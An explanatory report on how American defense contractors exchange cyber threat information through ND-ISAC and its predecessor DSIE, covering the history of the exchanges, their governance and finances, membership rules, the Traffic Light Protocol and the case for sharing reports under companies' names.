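# How defense contractors share threat information through the National Defense ISAC

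## Why defense contractors needed to exchange information about attacks

The National Defense Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ND-ISAC; older documents write NDISAC) is a nonprofit, formed in 2017, that American defense companies use to warn one another about threats to their networks and facilities. Its core is an older group of large contractors, the Defense Security Information Exchange (DSIE), whose members have told each other since the 2000s, by name and in confidence, how intruders are attacking them. Many of these companies compete for the same contracts. Several rival AI developers have had their own sharing agreement since March 2025 through a nonprofit called the Frontier Model Forum. The contractors have been sharing information for much longer, so the AI developers could look to them for rules to borrow.

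### What the intruders were after

The defense industrial base consists of the companies that design, make, supply and maintain what the US military uses. Verga (2008), then a senior Pentagon official, said it had more than 250,000 sites worldwide. Prime contractors contract directly with the Pentagon and hire subcontractors, so the drawings, test plans and manuals for a single aircraft are stored on many firms' computers.

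Contractors keep classified work on separate networks, but they do a great deal of other engineering on ordinary corporate networks connected to the internet and email. Much of this unclassified material is still sensitive, and US law forbids companies to export some of it without a license. A foreign military that wanted to catch up could get into these networks more easily than the classified ones.

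In 2005, British and American government computer security centers issued alerts about emails that were written to fool particular people and installed software for stealing files. A commission that reports to Congress on China described targeted intrusions into contractors' systems in 2008 and 2009. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, analysts at Lockheed Martin, recount this history in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They use the term "advanced persistent threat" for the attackers, meaning well-resourced groups that pursue the same kind of information for years and try again after every failure.

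One such campaign is known in detail because it was prosecuted in the United States. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with two people in China, from October 2008 to March 2014, to break into the computers of US companies, including Boeing's in Orange County, California. The two were Chinese military officers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. Su told them which people, companies and technologies to target. One of the officers broke in and emailed Su lists of the files he could reach. Su marked the ones worth stealing and translated some of the stolen material, and all three wrote reports on its value addressed to a department of the Chinese military's general staff. A federal judge sentenced Su to 46 months in prison.

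According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), Su went through one file list of 1,467 pages and picked out 146 files and folders. The group obtained the flight test plan for the F-35 fighter, which had taken skilled employees nearly 60,000 hours to produce. It also took a training presentation on the F-22's missile launcher and technical manuals for the C-17, a military transport aircraft. Prosecutors estimated that seven of the manuals had cost at least $1.5 million to write, while an expert for the defense estimated about $742,000.

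It is uncertain how much the group stole in total, because the figures come from the hackers themselves. The sentencing papers mention a claim of 85,000 C-17 files. The Register's *FBI: We found US MILITARY AIRCRAFT INTEL during raid on alleged Chinese hacker* (2014) reports a claim of 630,000 files and 65 gigabytes. Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) reports that there was no evidence that the C-17 data included anything classified.

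According to a footnote in the sentencing papers, investigators did not know whose computers some of the files had been stolen from, because many companies worked jointly on the projects and prime contractors had passed portions to others. A company could protect its own network perfectly and still have its design stolen through a partner, so even a selfish contractor has a reason to care whether other firms can detect an intruder.

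### How one victim's evidence protects another

An indicator is a technical trace of an attack that others can search for or block, such as a malicious internet address or a file's fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short string computed from the file's contents, and it is the same for every identical copy. Hutchins and colleagues also count patterns of behavior, such as a program contacting a certain address at a certain rate. The legal definition of a "cyber threat indicator" in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) is wider and also includes software weaknesses, ways of tricking a legitimate user, and the harm an incident caused.

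A command-and-control server is a computer that an attacker uses to direct malicious software inside a victim's network. The infected machine usually makes the first contact by sending a signal to the server, and from then on the attacker can send it commands.

Suppose an engineer at one company opens a malicious attachment, and a few days later an analyst notices that the engineer's computer contacts an unfamiliar address every ten minutes. The analyst finds that the address belongs to a command-and-control server and shares the address with a second company. The second company can then block the address and search its old records for machines that have already contacted it, which may reveal an intrusion the company had missed. It can do this without knowing who the attacker is or what the first company lost.

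The value of sharing information about attacks depends on attackers repeating themselves. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology built its sharing guidance around the observation that attackers often use similar tools and methods against several organizations, according to Route Fifty's *NIST drafts cyber threat info sharing guidance* (2014). Hutchins and colleagues give a worked example from Lockheed Martin, which received three malicious emails in March 2009.

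| | March 3 | March 4 | March 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's email address | First address | Same | New |
| Bait | PDF about an aerospace institute's committees | PDF about a missile defense conference | PowerPoint file about celebrities without makeup |
| Software flaw exploited | Known flaw in Adobe's PDF reader, not yet patched | Same | Flaw in PowerPoint, unknown to Microsoft |
| Internet address the sender used to reach webmail | First address | New | Same as March 4 |
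| Method of hiding the malicious files | First method and key | Same method and key | Same method, new key |
| Installer and backdoor | First version | Same | Same |
| Command-and-control server | First server | Same | Same |

The third email looked like somebody else's work because it had a new sender, new recipients and new bait. It also exploited a flaw for which no defense existed. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and issued a patch on May 12. Lockheed Martin's analysts still caught the email because they had collected traces of the first two attempts, and a few of those traces reappeared in the third. Hutchins and colleagues argue more generally that an intrusion has to pass through a series of stages, from choosing the target and delivering the malicious file to installing a backdoor and receiving commands from outside. Defenders who recognize a repeated element at any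 one stage can therefore stop the whole intrusion, even if the rest of it is new.

If the third email had gone to a different contractor that had not seen the first two, its analysts would have faced an unknown flaw and an unfamiliar sender, with nothing to compare them to. With Lockheed Martin's notes from March 4, they would have known to look for the webmail address, the backdoor and the server.

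That second company is hypothetical, though. The real example consists of three emails to one firm, which the firm's own analysts chose to illustrate their method. It shows an attacker reusing equipment against the same target within three weeks. The evidence helps another company only if the attacker uses the same equipment there. There is some reason to expect this. Hutchins and colleagues argue that intruders must reuse tools and servers to keep their attacks economical, and the FBI alleged that Su's group went from one defense contractor to another between 2009 and 2013. But The Register reports that the same hackers boasted of a "prodigious quantity of tools, routes and servers." A group like that loses little when defenders block one address. Sharing probably helps most when it is fast and includes things that are expensive for the attacker to replace.

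### The telephone companies' exchange and the first ISACs

The telecommunications industry worked out how to exchange information about attacks well before defense contractors did. In 1990 the National Security Council, the White House staff for defense and foreign policy, asked how industry and government could protect the telephone network, which the military and emergency services depended on, from hackers. It put the question to the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), through which companies advise the president. An NSTAC task force had found that hackers could already break into key switching systems, and that a determined adversary might degrade at least parts of the public network in one concerted attack.

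The result was the Network Security Information Exchange. Industry and government settled its charters in May 1991 and held the first joint meeting that June, according to *Network Security Information Exchange*, a fact sheet from CISA, the federal government's civilian cybersecurity agency. ND-ISAC's own history incorrectly dates the group's formation to around 1998.

It began as a small trial. Eight companies each supplied one or two experts, people whose jobs involved preventing, detecting or investigating break-ins. Federal agencies formed a parallel group of their own, and the two usually met together. The charter that NSTAC's task force reproduced in its 1991 report set simple rules for the company group:

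- It limited attendance, because of how sensitive the discussions were.
- It banned recording devices unless the group specifically authorized them.
- It required a nondisclosure arrangement among everyone in the room.
- It allowed summary notes, with limited distribution.

The experts were to meet regularly and whenever a serious attack occurred or seemed imminent. The group later began meeting every two months, and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom set up their own versions.

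Defense companies knew this format from the beginning. Martin Marietta, which later merged into Lockheed Martin, was among the first participants, and Boeing served on the task force. In the following decade, members from the defense industrial base used the model to create DSIE for their own industry.

Meanwhile the government had begun to promote a different kind of body, the information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63) on protecting systems essential to the economy and the government, such as power, banking and telecommunications. Private companies owned most of these systems. In a white paper on the directive, the Clinton Administration (1998) promised to "strongly encourage" the owners to create an ISAC. It would gather reports of threats and break-ins, analyze them, remove sensitive details and pass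 the results to industry and to a new warning center at the FBI. Officials left the design to the private sector but suggested as a model the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had technical expertise and no role in regulation or law enforcement.

The white paper describes a single center for all industries, but companies built a separate one for each industry. The financial industry launched the first in 1999. Nineteen technology companies announced the fourth in January 2001, when telecommunications and electric power already had theirs, according to *IT firms unite to share security info* (Nextgov, 2001). The administration's list of sectors did not include the defense industry. The directive made the Defense Department responsible for national defense as a function of government, but did not assign it an industry to work with.

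The telecommunications industry ended up with both kinds of body. Its ISAC was an existing operations center, staffed by companies and agencies, that took on that role in January 2000. The National Communications System's *Guide to Understanding the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications* (2001) describes a center that collects reports of outages and intrusions, removes sensitive details and distributes the results, with four levels of participation that determine how much each recipient sees. Such an ISAC can serve a whole industry, whereas the Network Security Information Exchange was a closed meeting of a few specialists who had promised to keep the discussions confidential.

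Congress then created a wider legal category, the information sharing and analysis organization (ISAO), in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The act defined an ISAO as "any formal or informal entity or collaboration" that public or private organizations create or use to gather and analyze information about the security of critical infrastructure, communicate it to help prevent or repair damage, and voluntarily pass it on to members, governments or others who can help. Congress has since added explicit references to cybersecurity risks and incidents. A group does not have to incorporate, register or obtain anyone's approval, so a few analysts with a mailing list could qualify.

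An ISAC is an ISAO that its industry recognizes as the place to pool information about threats. The National Council of ISACs, formed in 2003, brings these bodies together. In July 2026, it admitted an exchange for American schools.

### Sharing with peers, joining a program, filing a report

A defense contractor that discovers an intrusion may pass information along three routes, but accounts of "information sharing" often do not distinguish between them. In the earlier example, the company's analyst has just found a command-and-control server.

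The company can tell other contractors about the attack. DSIE and ND-ISAC exist for this kind of peer sharing. Companies choose to take part, and in return they get what other members have found.

A company can also tell the government about attacks through an information-sharing program. For defense contractors, the main one is DCISE, the Pentagon's center for exchanging cyber threat information with them. Here too, the company takes part voluntarily and gets information back, but it is dealing with its largest customer. The Clinton administration already treated this as a separate channel in 1998, when it specified that an ISAC was not to interfere with direct exchanges between companies and the government. In practice, the two channels can overlap. The telephone companies' experts, for example, usually met jointly with federal officials, even though each side had its own charter and chair.

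Defense contracts also require contractors to report certain incidents to the Pentagon, whether or not they belong to an information exchange. A company must file this report even if it has already told its peers about the incident.

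## How the exchange was formed and who may join

Some of the specialists who attended the telephone companies' exchange worked for firms that also supplied the military. They began sharing information about attacks on defense companies before defense contractors had an organization for doing so. Their group became DSIE, which changed its legal form several times as it took on more members, money and duties.

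### From an informal circle to a nonprofit

ND-ISAC's *DIB-ISAO Transition to NDISAC* describes the group of 2005 to 2007 as an "ad-hoc informal subset" of the telephone companies' exchange. The group's members already knew one another and had accepted the exchange's confidentiality rules, so they could start talking without setting anything up.

According to ND-ISAC's longer history, two developments led defense contractors to create a body of their own. Several years of informal exchange had built trust among them. The government had also begun to organize the protection of important industries by sector, under a 2003 White House directive, and wanted each industry to coordinate with it as a group. In 2007 the contractors formed a working group called the Defense Security Information Exchange within the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade association.

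In 2008, DSIE became the cyber security committee of the Defense Industrial Base Sector Coordinating Council, the industry body that deals with government on policy for protecting the sector. It also remained a working group of NDIA. The council and NDIA had close ties. In April 2010 the council's chairman was Barry Bates, a retired general and NDIA vice president, according to NDIA's *2010 Defense Industrial Base Critical Infrastructure Protection Conference (DIBCIP)* (2010). DSIE's chairman was Steve Lines, a director at the contractor Science Applications International Corporation.

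According to ND-ISAC, by 2014 DSIE had outgrown its place as a committee of a trade association. On March 10, 2015, its leaders incorporated it in the District of Columbia as the Defense Industrial Base Information Sharing and Analysis Organization (DIB-ISAO), which continued to do business as DSIE. The new corporation could collect dues and hire staff in its own name. A presidential order issued a month before the incorporation had promoted this kind of sharing between companies. The corporation mentioned the order in its first tax return, which is available on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings. The order may have influenced the timing or the choice of name, but ND-ISAC's history attributes the change to the group's growth.

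DSIE dealt with cyber threats and served mainly the large prime contractors. The last change came when its leaders wanted to cover physical security and insider threats (harm by people with legitimate access) as well, and to bring in suppliers. They established ND-ISAC as a separate nonprofit on August 11, 2017. On September 28 the board and members of DIB-ISAO voted to merge into it, according to ND-ISAC's *DSIE® Announces Creation of and Merger with NDISAC™*. DIB-ISAO was to dissolve, and DSIE was to continue inside ND-ISAC as a selective group with its own identity.

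ND-ISAC's pages give several different starting dates for this history because they count from different events:

- In 2005 the contractors began to exchange information informally.
- In 2006 the "legacy" of DSIE began, according to the longer history, which does not name an event for that year.
- In 2007 they created DSIE within NDIA. ND-ISAC counts DSIE's tenth anniversary from this date.
- In 2008 DSIE adopted its charter and joined the sector coordinating council's structure. ND-ISAC's *National Defense ISAC Announces Official Formation* (2017) treats this as the founding year.

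Government records fit the later dates. An agenda from the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (2008) for a meeting of industry and officials on February 26, 2008, lists a "Defense Information Security Exchange" among four topics. This is almost certainly DSIE with two words swapped, since ND-ISAC's own biography of one founder swaps the same words. CISA's *Defense Industrial Base Joint Quarterly Meeting Agenda* (2010) uses the correct name and sets aside the last 20 minutes of a meeting on April 26, 2010, for a partnership with DSIE. The agendas show that officials knew of the group by early 2008 but contain no evidence about 2005, so the account of the informal years relies on ND-ISAC's own statements.

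### Who runs ND-ISAC and who pays for it

Member companies elect ND-ISAC's board and pay almost all its costs. Its 2024 tax return, which Siviq also reproduces, summarizes the rules. Each full member has one vote in electing directors, whatever the company's size, and certain decisions need the members' approval. Affiliates, a second class, have no vote. The seven directors were unpaid and each worked about an hour a week, so a staff of eight did the daily work.

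The founding companies kept control of the board for years. ND-ISAC's *Board of Directors old* lists five directors, who worked for L3 Technologies, Lockheed Martin, General Electric, Boeing and Raytheon. Most headed or managed their companies' security teams. Four had sat on DIB-ISAO's board in 2015. Wayne Boline of Raytheon had chaired DSIE from 2011 to 2016, and Jay Weinstein of L3 chaired ND-ISAC's board through 2023. None of the five was a director in 2024, according to the filings in ProPublica's *National Defense Information Sharing And Analysis Center*.

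The executive director manages the staff and sits on the board without a vote, as Inside Defense reported. Carlos Kizzee held the post at DIB-ISAO and then at ND-ISAC until December 2018. His successor, Steve Shirley, had been executive director of the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, according to ND-ISAC's *National Defense ISAC Announces New Executive Director* (2018). That center runs DCISE, the government's exchange with contractors. Shirley's appointment meant that a former senior Pentagon official managed the companies' private exchange, though it gave the Pentagon no formal power over ND-ISAC.

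Tax filings give a fairly good picture of the money.

| Year | Organization | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DIB-ISAO | $1.01 million | $0.41 million |
| 2017 | DIB-ISAO | $2.05 million | $1.44 million |
| 2018 | ND-ISAC | $2.20 million | $1.91 million |
| 2019 | ND-ISAC | $2.04 million | $2.73 million |
| 2020 | ND-ISAC | $2.22 million | $2.17 million |
| 2021 | ND-ISAC | $2.60 million | $1.88 million |
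| 2022 | ND-ISAC | $3.03 million | $2.10 million |
| 2023 | ND-ISAC | $2.76 million | $2.35 million |
| 2024 | ND-ISAC | $2.76 million | $2.18 million |

DIB-ISAO started with two employees. In 2015 it collected $756,332 in dues and $258,166 in contributions. The public copy of its tax return does not name the donors. ND-ISAC has never reported any contributions, the category in which a government grant would normally appear. In 2024 it collected $2,914,000 in dues and earned less than $19,000 from selling services. Its total income was lower than its dues because it lost about $168,000 on fundraising events.

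Staff pay and benefits made up about four fifths of ND-ISAC's spending in 2024. The largest outside contract, worth $228,200, went to the technology company Cyware. ND-ISAC ended the year with net assets of $4.5 million, enough for about two years of spending at the 2024 rate. With these reserves, it does not need to please a government funder and could probably survive losing a few large members.

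When ND-ISAC was formed, it described itself as a 501(c)(6) organization, as DIB-ISAO had been. This is the tax category for business leagues, which promote their members' common interests. ND-ISAC's tax filings, however, place it under 501(c)(4), the category for social welfare organizations. Both kinds are exempt from income tax, but donors cannot deduct gifts to either as charitable contributions. The difference does not affect who elects the board.

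### The sector coordinating council

DSIE used to be a committee of the sector coordinating council. The relationship has since partly reversed, and ND-ISAC's staff now run the council's daily business. A charter that the council's members ratified in August 2024 sets out this arrangement (Defense Industrial Base Sector Coordinating Council, 2024).

The council and ND-ISAC do different jobs. The council tells the government what the industry needs and helps plan how the sector would respond to a disaster. Its counterpart is a Pentagon-led council of government agencies. A contractor that objects to a proposed security rule could raise the objection through the industry council. A contractor that finds a malicious address on its network would use ND-ISAC to warn others. The charter makes ND-ISAC the council's "operations and administrative arm."

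The executive director of ND-ISAC automatically becomes the council's vice chair for operations and administration, and handles its day-to-day communications with the Pentagon and other agencies. Mike Gordon of Lockheed Martin also held positions in both bodies, as vice chair of ND-ISAC's board and chair of the council. Sharing leaders saves money, since the council may not charge dues and ND-ISAC spent under $16,000 on it in 2024. But it also puts the head of a confidential exchange in regular contact with the members' biggest customer, so the members need clear rules about what that person may pass on.

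The council's membership rules are stricter on paper than any that ND-ISAC publishes. Each company or association has one vote, and a member that misses three meetings in a row loses its place. The vice chair may automatically enroll any ND-ISAC member that agrees to join. Other applicants must show that they do business in the United States, that they have a real stake in defense work or supply someone who does, and that no foreign power controls them.

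### Who may join

In 2015, DIB-ISAO had full members, who could vote, and associate members, who could not. Full members were companies with "operational responsibility" for protecting the Pentagon's information and assets, or the intellectual property of the Pentagon and private firms. Associate members were companies, organizations or individuals that supported the mission but did not qualify for full membership.

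Read literally, those rules would have let in a great many contractors, since almost any firm that handles military designs is responsible for protecting them. Yet ND-ISAC's announcements describe DSIE as "highly-selective" and mainly for the traditional primes, so it must have applied criteria beyond the published eligibility rules. Existing members may have approved each newcomer, or DSIE may have required a capable security team, but no public document gives the test.

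ND-ISAC's membership rule is much broader. Membership is open to all defense organizations, suppliers and contractors and to the firms they depend on, according to its *Who Can Join?*. That includes companies that deal with the Pentagon only indirectly and any organization whose services "may be critical" to the others. A machine shop that makes brackets for an aircraft manufacturer would qualify, and a power company that supplies the factory apparently would too.

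After a presidential memorandum on critical infrastructure in April 2024, the Pentagon encouraged all defense companies to join both ND-ISAC and the council, according to ND-ISAC. Tax filings show that ND-ISAC's income from dues and services barely changed that year, at about $2.93 million, compared with $2.90 million in 2023 and $3.06 million in 2022. It may have gained small members that pay little, but there is no sign in these totals that suppliers joined in large numbers.

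Companies considering membership would want to know several other things that ND-ISAC leaves off its public membership pages.

ND-ISAC gives no count of its members. The nearest public list is the sector council's membership list in CISA's *Defense Industrial Base Sector*, which has more than 150 organizations, from Boeing and Lockheed Martin to Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer and small manufacturers. ND-ISAC's membership may differ from this list because companies can join either one without the other. The list is also somewhat out of date, since it still includes United Technologies, which merged with Raytheon in 2020 to form what is now RTX.

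ND-ISAC does not publish its membership fees, but its tax return shows the total it collects. If 100 companies had shared the 2024 dues equally, each would have paid about $29,000. With 300 companies, the figure would have been about $9,700. Actual fees may well vary with company size. Even the lower figure is a serious expense for a small supplier, especially since the Pentagon's program charges no fee. Contractors in that program need only a certificate for encrypted email, which costs a few hundred dollars, according to ExecutiveGov.

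According to ND-ISAC, applicants first fill out an inquiry form, and members sign a mutual non-disclosure agreement. ND-ISAC does not describe the steps in between, so it is unclear whether staff check an applicant's security or whether existing members can object. It is also unclear how ND-ISAC would expel a company that leaked information.

The 2024 tax return does not show which firms are full members and which are affiliates. Votes do not depend on a firm's size, so if most suppliers are full members, they could eventually outvote the primes that founded the exchange. If most are affiliates, the wider membership pays for a service it cannot control.

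ND-ISAC's eligibility list does not mention nationality or ownership. The only public rule on either is the council's, which excludes companies that a foreign power controls. The law that the charter cites uses "foreign power" mainly for governments and the bodies they direct, so a privately owned foreign group can qualify. The council's members include the American arms of Airbus, BAE Systems, Leonardo and Saab, as well as Rolls-Royce Holdings, which is British. Some of these companies may also belong to ND-ISAC, but the council's list does not show whether they do.

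### Why a larger group is harder to trust

DSIE's members see which company supplied each piece of information, a practice called named sharing. A company that reports an intrusion therefore admits to every other member that somebody got past its defenses. It has to trust them not to repeat this or use it against the company when they compete for a contract.

The number of such relationships rises much faster than the number of members. In a group of *n* companies, each company has *n* − 1 others to trust. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Twelve companies make 66 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so a group about eight times as large has 75 times as many relationships.

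The practical burden is smaller than this arithmetic suggests, because members all sign the same agreement instead of negotiating 4,950 contracts, and most of them will rarely deal with most of the others. But a signature does not show whether the people at another company are careful. Analysts in a group of 12 can find out by meeting everyone, while those in a group of 100 mostly have to rely on the organization's judgment.

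The chance of a leak also grows with each company that hears a secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 99 percent chance of keeping a particular secret, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is then about 89 percent for 12 companies and about 37 percent for 100.

A small group protects few companies. A dozen prime contractors might share everything they know and still lose designs through a supplier that never learned about an address all 12 had blocked a month earlier.

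Members of the industry recognized this problem early. In 2009 a conference session proposed that DSIE's prime contractors should nominate subcontractors to join its online portal, according to NDIA's *Information Sharing / Cyber Security Breakout Session Recap*. The participants also wanted industry and government to fund a team that would help get threat information to smaller companies. (They made a separate proposal about the government's own access to DSIE.)

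Nomination would have eased the trust problem, because each newcomer would have had a sponsor that knew it. A prime already inspects its suppliers' work and has commercial leverage over them if they misbehave. But a supplier might have hesitated to report an intrusion in front of the customer that nominated it, and a company that no prime would nominate could not have joined. More companies would also have been able to see everything on the portal, unless DSIE had limited the nominated firms' access. Nothing public shows whether DSIE adopted the idea.

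### An inner group within a wider membership

In 2017, ND-ISAC's founders kept DSIE as a small inner group and opened the organization around it to everyone else. Mark Ackerman of Boeing, a DSIE board member, said the new body would allow "tiered sharing" between companies of all sizes.

This could work because it requires far fewer relationships. Suppose 12 of the 100 companies form the inner group, with 66 relationships among themselves, as before. If each of the other 88 deals only with ND-ISAC's staff, that adds 88 relationships, for a total of 154 instead of 4,950.

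Suppose one of the 12 traces an intrusion to a command-and-control server. It tells only the other 11 and the staff that its network was breached, how the attacker got in and what the attacker's software did. The staff then send the server's address to the 88 outer members without naming the victim, so that even a small supplier can check its own network for the address.

Outer members get a worse service under such a scheme. They receive the address later than the inner group, and they cannot call the victim's analyst to ask whether it also hosts legitimate websites that they should not block. They may also have less reason to contribute, and inner members could come to feel that they do most of the work while others benefit. ND-ISAC offers smaller companies mentoring by experienced security teams, which might help with both problems if some of those companies become useful contributors.

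How closely ND-ISAC followed this model is uncertain. Defense Daily reported in 2017 that all ND-ISAC members would have full access to DSIE's security and data tools. Suppliers would then have had the same tools as the prime contractors, but might not have been included in the same discussions. In its announcements, ND-ISAC does not explain who would decide what information left the inner group, how quickly it would reach other members, or how a supplier could join that group.

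It is unclear whether DSIE still exists as a separate group. ND-ISAC's *NDISAC Overview* calls ND-ISAC the "umbrella organization" for DSIE, which implies two groups. But ND-ISAC's About page says ND-ISAC was "formerly known as" both DIB-ISAO and DSIE, which suggests DSIE was just an earlier name. The About page is probably the later of the two sources because it uses the newer, hyphenated spelling of ND-ISAC.

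The program description in ND-ISAC's 2024 tax return also does not mention DSIE. ND-ISAC's current membership page describes named sharing as the general practice among members "of all sizes," though DSIE's members were once known for it. The simplest explanation is that ND-ISAC has extended DSIE's methods to its whole membership and stopped presenting DSIE as a separate tier. The large contractors may still have a private group, since ND-ISAC would have little reason to advertise one. If they do not, ND-ISAC is now asking a much larger and more varied group of companies to confide in one another by name, and it depends more on its confidentiality rules than DSIE did.

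## The rules that let competitors share

ND-ISAC's members generally share information with one another under their own companies' names, but they may not reveal a source to anyone outside. The 2019 leaflet *About NDISAC* calls the practice among members "full attribution." Here "attribution" means identifying the company that made the report, though security analysts usually use the word for identifying an attacker. If Boeing posted a malicious address, Raytheon could block it but could not tell a customer or a newspaper that Boeing had found it.

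The word "generally" allows for exceptions. In its longer history, ND-ISAC writes more cautiously that DSIE members did "a large amount" of their sharing by name. It does not give a percentage in either place.

### The agreement and the labels

Members sign a mutual non-disclosure agreement, in which each company promises to keep the others' information confidential. A company that broke the agreement could presumably be sued. ND-ISAC has not published the text, so outsiders cannot tell what penalties it contains or whether the duties continue after a company leaves.

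Analysts also need quick guidance about individual reports. Someone who receives a malicious address in the middle of the night has no time to ask a lawyer whether to send it to the company's outside security firm. The Traffic Light Protocol uses color labels to show how far a recipient may pass information on. A British government center created it in 1999, according to SecurityWeek (2022). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) now maintains it and released the current version, 2.0, in August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

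| Label | Who may receive the information | When a source might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients, such as the people at a meeting | Acting on the information carries a serious risk to someone's privacy, reputation or operations |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | Recipients need colleagues' help to act, but release outside the organization would be risky |
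| Amber | The same people, plus clients of the organization who need to know | Clients must also protect themselves |
| Green | Peers and partners in the recipient's community, but not through public channels | The wider community should be aware of the threat |
| Clear | Anyone | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

The source chooses the label and may add restrictions. A recipient who wants to share more widely must get the source's explicit permission. Older documents use White for what is now Clear, and version 2.0 added Amber+Strict.

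ND-ISAC allows only members to receive information marked Amber or Red, which is stricter than FIRST's ordinary Amber. A member that runs security for other firms could normally pass an Amber warning to those clients, but under ND-ISAC's rule it could do so only if they were members too. The rule is closer to Amber+Strict, with all of ND-ISAC as the organization. FIRST's definitions allow this, since an "organization" can be as broad as the whole membership of a sharing group. ND-ISAC stated its rule when the older version was in force and has not explained publicly how it adapted to the new one.

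The rule does not entitle every member to see everything. If five analysts discuss a Red report at a meeting, they may not pass it on, even to other members.

The labels cover how widely information may be shared, but not whether its source may be named. FIRST distinguishes its protocol from the Chatham House Rule, under which people at a meeting may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it. ND-ISAC in effect combines the two. If a member marks an address Green, other members may send it to security teams elsewhere without naming the company that found it.

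CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol* (2022) states that the protocol "is not legally binding." An analyst who forwards an Amber report to an outsider has ignored a request, but has breached a legal duty only if a contract requires compliance with the labels. ND-ISAC's agreement may include such a requirement, but this can't be confirmed without the text.

### Anonymous sharing through the portal

ND-ISAC also advertises a secure portal that "enables anonymous information sharing." The phrase appears in the 2019 leaflet and on ND-ISAC's *Membership Benefits* page. This seems to contradict the practice of sharing by name, but there are several ways the two could fit together:

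- Members may sign their reports by default and withhold their names when a report is especially sensitive.
- Staff may remove the names before they send a small group's reports to the wider membership.
- "Anonymous" may describe only what ND-ISAC passes to the government or to other industries.

ND-ISAC lists anonymity among the portal's benefits for members, which most naturally means that members can choose to withhold their names. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015) mentions a "Defense Industrial Base ISAC" whose members could share anonymously with each other and with the government. That may have been a different organization from DSIE.

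ND-ISAC does not say how many reports are anonymous or whether its staff can see who sent them. If the staff know the source, they can vouch for it and pass questions back to it, so an unsigned report loses only some of its value. If nobody knows the source, members have to judge the report on its contents alone.

### How far to trust a report

ND-ISAC favors naming the source mainly because it lets members judge at once how reliable a report is. Reliability matters because blocking an address can do harm. If the address also hosts a supplier's ordering system, for example, a company that blocks it could interrupt its own production.

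Suppose that blocking a truly malicious address is worth 100 to a company, and that blocking a harmless one costs it 200. If *p* is the probability that the address is malicious, the expected value of blocking it is

100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 200.

The expected value of blocking the address is positive only when *p*, the probability that the report is right, is greater than 2/3. If an anonymous report has a 0.6 chance of being right, the expected value is −20, so the company should not block the address. If the same report came from a named company with a good record, the probability might be 0.9. The expected value would then be +70, and the company should block the address.

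Names also let a company sort good reports from bad ones. Suppose half of all reports come from careful members who are right 90 percent of the time, and half from careless members who are right 30 percent of the time. Without names, every report has a 60 percent chance of being right, and the company blocks nothing. With names, it acts on the careful members' reports and ignores the others, for an average gain of 35 per report.

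The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that names matter most when a wrong decision would be expensive. If blocking a harmless address cost 50 instead of 200, the threshold would fall to 1/3, and the company should block the address even on an anonymous report.

Knowing the source of a report does not guarantee that the report is accurate, although ND-ISAC's history says that a known source gives members "absolute confidence in the data validity." A respected company can misread its own records, and an intruder who controlled one of its accounts could post false reports in its name.

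A company could also judge a source's reliability without knowing the source's real name, if it could see that source's record. *TRADE* (2021) proposes an exchange where participants stay anonymous to one another but registrars hold them accountable, and where access to information depends partly on reputation. Anonymity would work less well among a dozen large contractors, because the details of an attack might reveal which of them had suffered it.

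The main objection to named reports is that companies afraid of looking incompetent may report less, and a reliable label doesn't help if the report is never sent. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) describes a conflict between companies' desire for anonymity when they supply information and their desire for proof of a reputable source when they receive it.

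Two stock market studies found that companies lost value after publicly announcing breaches. A confidential report to other security teams should do less damage. A company can also share much of what it knows without admitting to a breach. For instance, three malicious emails sent to Lockheed Martin yielded addresses and file traces even though its analysts caught the third one.

Chris Folk of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, made a similar point at the Department of Homeland Security's *Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations Public Meeting* (2015), saying that information about compromises was the hardest kind to share and probably the least valuable. This was one experienced person's judgment, and there are exceptions. For example, companies often discover a command-and-control server only because malware inside their own network has contacted it.

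### Asking the company that found it

A recipient that knows a report's source can ask the source questions. Suppose a company receives the report with a 60 percent chance of being right and phones the analyst who wrote it. The analyst has an 80 percent chance of supplying convincing further evidence if the address is malicious, and a 20 percent chance of sounding convincing even if it is harmless.

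A convincing answer raises the probability that the address is malicious from 0.6 to about 0.86, which makes blocking it worth about 57. An unconvincing answer lowers the probability to about 0.27, and the company leaves the address alone. The company will get a convincing answer 56 percent of the time, so the phone call is worth 32 on average. Without the call, the company would not have blocked the address and would have gained nothing.

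In conversation, analysts can also describe details that a list of addresses leaves out, such as how the attacker moved through the network and which countermeasures failed. In a press release from NC4 (2015), which ran DSIE's exchange, Wayne Boline, then DSIE's chairman, attributed part of the group's success to personal relationships and confidentiality. This is weak evidence because both NC4 and Boline had a reason to praise the exchange, but it is consistent with the argument for letting analysts talk directly.

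The more detail a company gives, the more its competitors can infer. If a company reports that attackers sent one of its engineers an email about a particular radar, a rival might guess that the company is preparing a bid for that radar. An account of what the attackers took might reveal which of the company's designs may no longer be secret. The Congressional Research Service adds that some defense contractors sell cybersecurity services, so they may prefer to sell a successful countermeasure rather than give it away. ND-ISAC's members could limit these risks by letting only security staff see the reports, but those staff would still know what they had read, even if they had signed a confidentiality agreement.

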